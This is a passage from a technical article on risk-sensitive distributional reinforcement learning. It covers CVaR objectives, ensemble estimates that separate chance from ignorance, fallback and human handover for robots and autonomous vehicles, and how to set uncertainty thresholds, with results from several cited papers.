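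*Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that Lim and Malik did not prove that their update converges, and that errors in the learned distribution also affect the moving target. Training may therefore never reach the fixed point.

### Which formulation suits which task

Static CVaR with the stock suits episodes with a clear start and end in which losses can offset gains, such as the energy used on a delivery round. The designer must define an episode, because protecting the worst tenth of days is a different goal from protecting the worst tenth of trips. Developers who train policies directly on the worst episodes should consider adding the stock too. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* describes the common version of that method, in which the policy's only input is the current state, which may not include how the episode has gone so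 far.

Injuries to other people should not be added to the same stock as delivery rewards. Whether the robot is ahead of or behind schedule does not change the danger to a cyclist, so it should not change how freely the robot may cross. A separate limit on harm to others, applied at every crossing, is easier to justify.

Nested risk is a reasonable choice for equipment that runs continuously and has no natural starting point for measuring a total. The designer should begin with α close to 1, simulate long runs to see how cautious the agent really is, and repeat the test whenever the length of a step changes. For undiscounted tasks with a fixed horizon, exponential utility gives consistent decisions without a stock, though it is very sensitive to the worst outcome.

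Per-step CVaR is adequate when one risky decision dominates the task and nothing before it affects the total. In other tasks it is a heuristic, and the developer should compare it with a mean-greedy agent on the CVaR of complete episodes. That comparison uses totals from real or simulated episodes, so it is still informative when the critic's risk estimates are wrong.

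## Separating chance from ignorance and handing over

Every rule for caution uses the critic's predicted return distribution. In a situation unlike anything in the training data, that prediction may be little better than a guess, and the shape of the distribution may not show this. An agent that should hand over in such cases, either to a fallback policy (a simple, trusted behaviour such as braking) or to a person, needs a separate measure of its own ignorance.

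### Why one critic cannot report its own ignorance

A neural network predicts a return distribution for any input, but training fits its quantiles only to the situations in the data. Everywhere else, the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and it may be wide or a single spike at +10.

Very little data can be as misleading as none. After the ten safe crossings in the first section, for example, the quantiles that fit the data best are all +10, so the predicted variance is zero and CVaR is +10 at every level. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) describes an IQN's output as a maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the best fit to the data and does not account for missing knowledge. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the predicted spread approaches the true randomness of the environment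 as data accumulates. Until then, the spread depends on both chance and the agent's ignorance.

Hidden state also widens the prediction. Suppose a parked van blocks the robot's view of the road. One time in five a car is behind it, and crossing then ends in a collision a quarter of the time. The camera image is the same with or without the car, so a well-trained critic predicts a 5% collision risk, as it would for an open road with a 5% risk. Training on more crossings past the van would not narrow this prediction, but edging forward to look would.

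### Splitting the variance with an ensemble

The usual remedy is to train several critics, called an ensemble, from different random starting weights and on different samples of the data. Their predictions should be similar where data are plentiful but may differ more where data are scarce, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of ignorance.

Carrasco-Davis and colleagues restate a decomposition that Clements and colleagues introduced in 2020. If θₖ(τ) is the τ-quantile that member k predicts, the total variance over all members and quantiles is the sum of two parts:

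chance = variance over τ of (the average of θₖ(τ) over members)

ignorance = average over τ of (the variance of θₖ(τ) over members)

Suppose two members each predict two equally likely returns for the same action, (4, 8) and (0, 12). Averaging them quantile by quantile gives (2, 10), whose variance of 16 is the chance part. The members predict 4 and 0 at the lower quantile, and 8 and 12 at the upper one. Each pair has a variance of 4, so the ignorance part is 4. The two parts sum to 20, which is the variance of all four numbers taken together.

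Many agents measure ignorance more simply, by the variance of the members' means. Here both means are 6, so this measure is zero. Yet the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two predictions is 4, and their CVaR values at α = 0.5 are 4 and 0. If the alternative action guaranteed a return of 3, the choice of a robot maximising CVaR(0.5) would depend on which member it used.

The table compares four measures on this pair and on a second pair that disagrees only about the better outcome.

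| Measure of disagreement | (4, 8) and (0, 12) | (4, 8) and (4, 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the means | 0 | 1 |
| Average variance at each quantile | 4 | 2 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance | 4 | 2 |
| Variance of CVaR(0.5) | 4 | 0 |

The second pair's disagreement does not change the CVaR measure or affect a cautious choice at that level, but it may still be a sign that the situation is unfamiliar.

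None of these measures detects an error that all members share. Any sample drawn from ten safe crossings contains only safe crossings, so every member may settle on +10. Disagreement can show that a situation differs from the training data, but not that the data lack a rare event. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues address shared errors by also measuring how far the predictions are from the training target. They use the result to choose which stored experiences to replay, and their agent outperformed standard quantile agents on Atari. However, the target depends on the reward and the next state, which are unknown until the agent acts, so it can't be used to trigger a handover beforehand.

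### Ensemble Quantile Networks

Hoel and colleagues combine an ensemble of ten IQNs with a fallback policy. Each member adds the outputs of two networks, one that learns and one whose random weights never change. In familiar situations, the learning network compensates for the random one. In unfamiliar situations it has not learned to do so, and the members' predictions differ. Training works as follows:

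1. At the start of each episode, pick one member at random and let it choose every action by its own highest mean return.
2. After each step, add the transition to each member's memory with probability 0.5, so that the members learn from different data.
3. Update every member with the quantile Huber loss, using its own predictions for the next state.

After training, the agent picks the action with the highest mean return, averaged over all members. It takes that action only if the variance across quantiles, after averaging over the members, is below σₐ² and the variance of the members' means is below σₑ². Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

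For (4, 8) and (0, 12), the first variance is 16 and the second is zero. The total variance is 20, and the remaining 4 counts towards neither limit. With σₐ = 5 and σₑ = 1, the agent would go ahead despite the disagreement about the worst outcome.

In the test scenario, a simulated 12-metre truck must cross an intersection where obstacles hide some of the traffic. The reward is +10 for getting across and −10 for a collision or a near miss. The cars ignore the truck, which makes collisions more common than they would be in reality.

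In sparse traffic, ordinary IQN agents with no fallback collided in 10.8% of episodes. In one such episode, the agent predicted a small probability of a negative return but drove on at full speed because it maximised the mean return. Agents trained to maximise CVaR(0.5) slowed down and collided in 0.1% of episodes, though they took about 50% longer to cross. The problem was the decision rule, so fixing it did not require a measure of ignorance.

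Dense traffic tested the limits themselves. The table averages five training runs, each tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble, σₐ = 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| Ensemble, σₐ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble, σₐ = 1.5 and σₑ = 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

Adding the ignorance limit removed the last collisions and took less than two seconds more, while tightening the chance limit alone took 24 seconds more. Hoel and colleagues suggest that some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the members still disagree about them. However, with a true collision rate of 0.3%, 1,000 independent episodes would have no collisions about one time in 20.

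In a further test, the researchers took the agents outside their training data by raising the cars' maximum speed from 15 metres per second to as much as 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so that hidden traffic would not affect the result. Without an ignorance limit, collisions increased with the cars' speed. A strict enough limit prevented the increase, but more episodes ran out of time with the truck still waiting. Ensembles with too few members, or with too little weight on the random networks, were worse at detecting the danger.

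A novel speed is easy to detect because the agent receives speed directly as a number. If a sensor misclassified an unfamiliar vehicle as an ordinary car, the ensemble members would all receive a familiar input, and their estimates would probably agree. Training the ensemble also took 96 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 24 for a single IQN.

### Planning with hidden state

An ensemble doesn't solve the problem of the parked van. With enough data, every member predicts the same 5% risk, and their agreement correctly indicates that the risk comes from chance, not ignorance. But the robot can still do better by looking. If it crossed only when the road was clear and waited otherwise, its mean return would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 instead of 7, not counting any return lost by looking.

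An agent that cannot see the full state can keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state. *Reinforcement Learning under State and Outcome Uncertainty* (Preuett, Zhang and Ahmad, 2025) extends return distributions to this setting. For each plan, the method stores one return distribution per hidden state, then mixes them in proportion to the belief.

The stored return distribution for CROSS is a certain +10 if there is no car, and a 25% chance of −50 if there is one. Suppose the robot hears an engine, which happens 90% of the time when there is a car and 15% of the time when there is not. Bayes' rule raises the probability of a car from 0.2 to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.12) = 0.6, which changes the weights on the two stored distributions but not the distributions themselves. The collision risk becomes 15% and the mean return of CROSS falls to 1, so the robot should wait.

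A cautious agent has to mix the return distributions for the possible situations before it measures risk. CVaR(0.1) is +10 without a car and −50 with one. If the agent believes a car is present with probability 0.2, the weighted average of these values is −2, but the mixed distribution has a CVaR(0.1) of −20.

Preuett and colleagues prove that the Bellman update for a fixed policy is a contraction over beliefs, because a belief can be treated as a fully visible state. When the agent also improves its policy, they prove convergence only if there is a single best policy. They also argue that a finite set of stored distributions is enough for an agent that maximises the mean, but they replace each distribution with its average, so the argument does not extend to CVaR. In their convergence proofs, they also average each reward over the hidden states, which discards some of the spread a cautious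 agent needs to account for.

The experiments confirm the method works on very small problems. On a five-by-five grid with a locked door and on a two-state problem with a noisy sensor, it found nearly the same values as a standard planner that stores only averages. On the grid it took 55 seconds, while the standard planner took 0.014. It also has to be given a model of how the environment and the sensors behave, which a robot on a real street doesn't have.

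### Asking someone who can see more

An agent can also ask for help when its returns vary widely. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Singi, He and colleagues, 2023) tested this in simulated grids. Its agent learns the mean and variance of the return, and requests an expert's action when the variance reaches a threshold. The expert in these tests was a program that always gave the best move.

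In two of the grids, the agent moved in its chosen direction only 45% of the time and otherwise moved at random, while the expert's moves never failed. In a third grid, the agent saw only the five-by-five area around it, so different places could look identical. The learned variance was high near traps in the first two grids and in the ambiguous places in the third. Six to eight of the ten states with the highest estimated variance were also among the ten with the highest true variance.

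These agents had little to learn from more data, so their variance mostly measured chance and hidden state. Asking the expert still made sense because the expert could avoid the random moves or see the whole map. But a person watching the robot's camera feed would know no more than the robot about what was behind the van.

A rival agent learned when to ask for help by being penalized for each request during training. In the grids with random moves, this took about 70,000 requests per agent, while Singi and colleagues' variance-based agent needed none before deployment. In the grid with the limited view, the variance-based agent also earned more reward than the rival when it could ask only a few times. But in one of the other grids, the rival did better by heading for a risky shortcut where it had learned it would get help. The variance-based agent avoided the shortcut because it had learned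 its route as if no help would be available.

### Advice during training

Help can also improve what an agent learns. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained cars to cross intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. The expert was the simulator's own rule-based driver, which has information that the car's sensors do not provide.

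The car asks for advice when either kind of uncertainty is high compared with its recent values. The best version measures ignorance by the variance of the members' CVaR estimates, and chance by the variance in the lower tail of the chosen action's returns. After asking, the car follows the expert for five steps and must then drive alone for at least five, so it can receive advice during at most half of its training.

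On new intersections, and without the expert, the success rate rose from 67.0% to 73.5% in fairly dense traffic and from 55.3% to 60.7% in the densest. The standard deviations were about 3 to 7 percentage points. Raising the advice limit to three-quarters of training lowered success to 64.2% and 47.1%, worse than with no advice. Taking advice for only one step at a time brought no clear benefit. The main comparison was with an IQN that received no advice, so it does not show how much of the gain came from asking at the right moments.

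In a final test, the car braked to a stop whenever the chance measure exceeded the 90th percentile of its values in a validation set. This raised the success rate in the less dense traffic to 76%.

### Learning from people who take over

A human supervisor can decide when to intervene instead of waiting for a request. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistent such decisions are. Two operators each watched 100 videos of robot failures five times and marked when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the interventions shifted by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% shifted by more than 3.3 seconds.

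A critic that treats each takeover as an exact signal of failure learns from contradictory examples. GAINS instead learns a distribution of returns, with a reward of +10 for completing the task and −1 just before a takeover. It drops the highest predicted returns from its training targets to limit overestimation. To choose an action, it samples several candidates from its policy and takes the one whose lower return quantiles have the highest average. The paper gives the quantile cut-off in only one case, where it is 0.7, which is only mildly cautious.

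In a simulated task of pushing boxes into place, GAINS succeeded in 94% of attempts, 44 percentage points more than a method that learns average returns from takeovers. Without the cautious choice of actions, the success rate fell by 13.4% and there were an average of 28 more safety violations during training. In the simulations, people decided when to intervene, but a trained program supplied the corrections. With real operators and robots, GAINS learned to pick up a spoon and insert a USB plug with over 90% success within an hour.

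The penalty for takeovers partly addresses the problem of the supervised robot at the kerb. Its supervisor prevented nine in ten collisions, which raised the CVaR(0.1) of CROSS from −20 to +7. A penalty of 1 per rescue would lower that figure only to about 6.6. Restoring it to −20 would require a penalty of 60 per rescue, the difference between a safe crossing and a collision. A penalty that large would make the robot too timid if the supervisor often intervened unnecessarily.

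GAINS does not separate chance from ignorance. The spread of its predictions depends on both how hard the task is and how inconsistent the operators are, so a wide distribution would not by itself show that the robot needed help.

### Tightening the safety limits instead of switching

In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of five critics to adjust how strictly a safety filter corrects a simulated car, rather than switching to a fallback all at once. The filter changes the car's chosen steering and acceleration as little as possible while keeping it away from other vehicles and the edge of the road.

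For each obstacle, the filter calculates a margin h, the squared distance to the obstacle minus the squared minimum safe distance. Suppose h is 100 and the filter normally lets it shrink by a tenth per step, or 10. The filter might allow a fall of 15 when the critics' uncertainty is low, but only 5 when it is high, or even require h to grow. The filter becomes stricter than normal above the 95th percentile of uncertainty, and tightens twice as fast above the 97.5th.

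The table shows results, in per cent, for left turns in traffic denser than in training. Violations include collisions and breaches of traffic rules.

| Version | Success | Froze | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 83.3 | 1.2 | 15.5 |
| Fixed filter | 8.5 | 88.1 | 3.4 |
| Filter adjusted by uncertainty | 86.3 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Switch to a recovery policy | 36.9 | 47.3 | 15.8 |

The car had the fewest violations with the fixed filter because it hardly moved. With the adjusted filter, it had half as many violations as with no filter and still finished its turns. In another scenario, three crashed cars blocked the intersection. Uncertainty rose sharply as the car approached, and the filter made the car brake, creep around the wreckage and give way to another vehicle.

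This design relies heavily on the critics. When h is zero, the normal rule does not let it fall further, which keeps the car out of the unsafe zone. Loosening the rule removes that guarantee. If all five critics were wrong in the same way, the filter would loosen the rule just when the car needed it.

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold triggers many false alarms, and a high one misses dangers. Zhang sets the threshold for the power-grid agent from a chosen rate of missed dangers:

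1. Collect states that the agent did not train on.
2. Keep the critical ones, where the agent does much worse than a reference policy in reward or safety cost.
3. Calculate the ensemble's disagreement about the agent's action in each critical state.
4. To miss about 5% of such states, set the threshold at the 5th percentile of these scores. With 200 critical states, this is roughly the tenth-lowest score.

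The score is the average squared 2-Wasserstein distance between each member's prediction and the ensemble's average quantiles. It equals the ignorance part of Clements and colleagues' decomposition, so it would be 4 for the pair (4, 8) and (0, 12).

The procedure does not limit false alarms, and there can be many when dangers are rare. Suppose the robot would make a serious mistake in 100 of 100,000 crossings. A threshold that catches 95 of these, but also flags 5% of the ordinary crossings, triggers 5,090 handovers, of which fewer than one in 50 are necessary. If each handover loses 2 points to delay and each prevented collision saves 60, the handovers lose 10,180 points and save 5,700.

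A higher threshold might catch 80 mistakes and flag 1% of ordinary crossings. The points lost to handovers would fall to 2,158 and the points saved to 4,800, so handovers would be worthwhile on average. But the robot would miss 20 dangers instead of five. If that is unacceptable to the people at risk, the developer needs a better measure of ignorance, because no threshold on the current one gives both few misses and few false alarms.

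Three details can also make a threshold fail:

- **Units:** like the settings of the variance and exponential rules, σₐ and σₑ must change if the designer rescales the rewards.
- **Moving percentiles:** a threshold based on recent values suits training, where uncertainty falls over time. In deployment, it would rise in an unfamiliar town and come to treat high ignorance as normal.
- **Certain disasters:** if every member predicts a return of exactly −50, both the spread and the disagreement are zero. The agent needs a separate rule for actions whose predicted returns are too low.

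The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. High ignorance is a reason to hand over now and collect data from similar situations for training. When the ensemble agrees that an action is risky, more training data will not help, and the robot should choose a safer action or look for more information.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Hoel and colleagues note that a fallback that always stopped the truck could leave it standing in the intersection and cause more collisions. Their fallback therefore stops the truck only if it can stop before the intersection, and otherwise follows the agent's choice. At 15 metres per second, with braking limited to 3 metres per second squared, the truck needs 37.5 metres to stop. If the agent fails the uncertainty test closer to the intersection than that, the fallback still follows the agent's choice.

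Handing over to a person also takes time. A truck at that speed travels 50 metres in 3.3 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues sometimes found that one operator's timing varied by that much between viewings of the same video. A remote operator who has not been watching would also need time to understand the scene. The vehicle needs an automatic behaviour that stays safe at least until then.

Other fallbacks have weaknesses too. Zhang's power-grid agent falls back on an optimisation program that finds the cheapest action within the network's limits for a single period, so it can cause trouble later, such as by draining a battery before demand peaks. Any fallback that uses the same faulty sensors as the agent may repeat the agent's mistake. A fallback can also last forever, because waiting does not make an unfamiliar situation familiar, so the robot needs a time limit after which it calls for help.

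Developers can test a fallback like any other policy, by starting rollouts from the states where the handover would happen. Suppose the robot is halfway across the road, and it collides in 10% of rollouts if it continues and in 30% if it stops. It should keep going even if its critics disagree with each other. The check for ignorance has to come earlier, at the kerb, where the robot can still wait.
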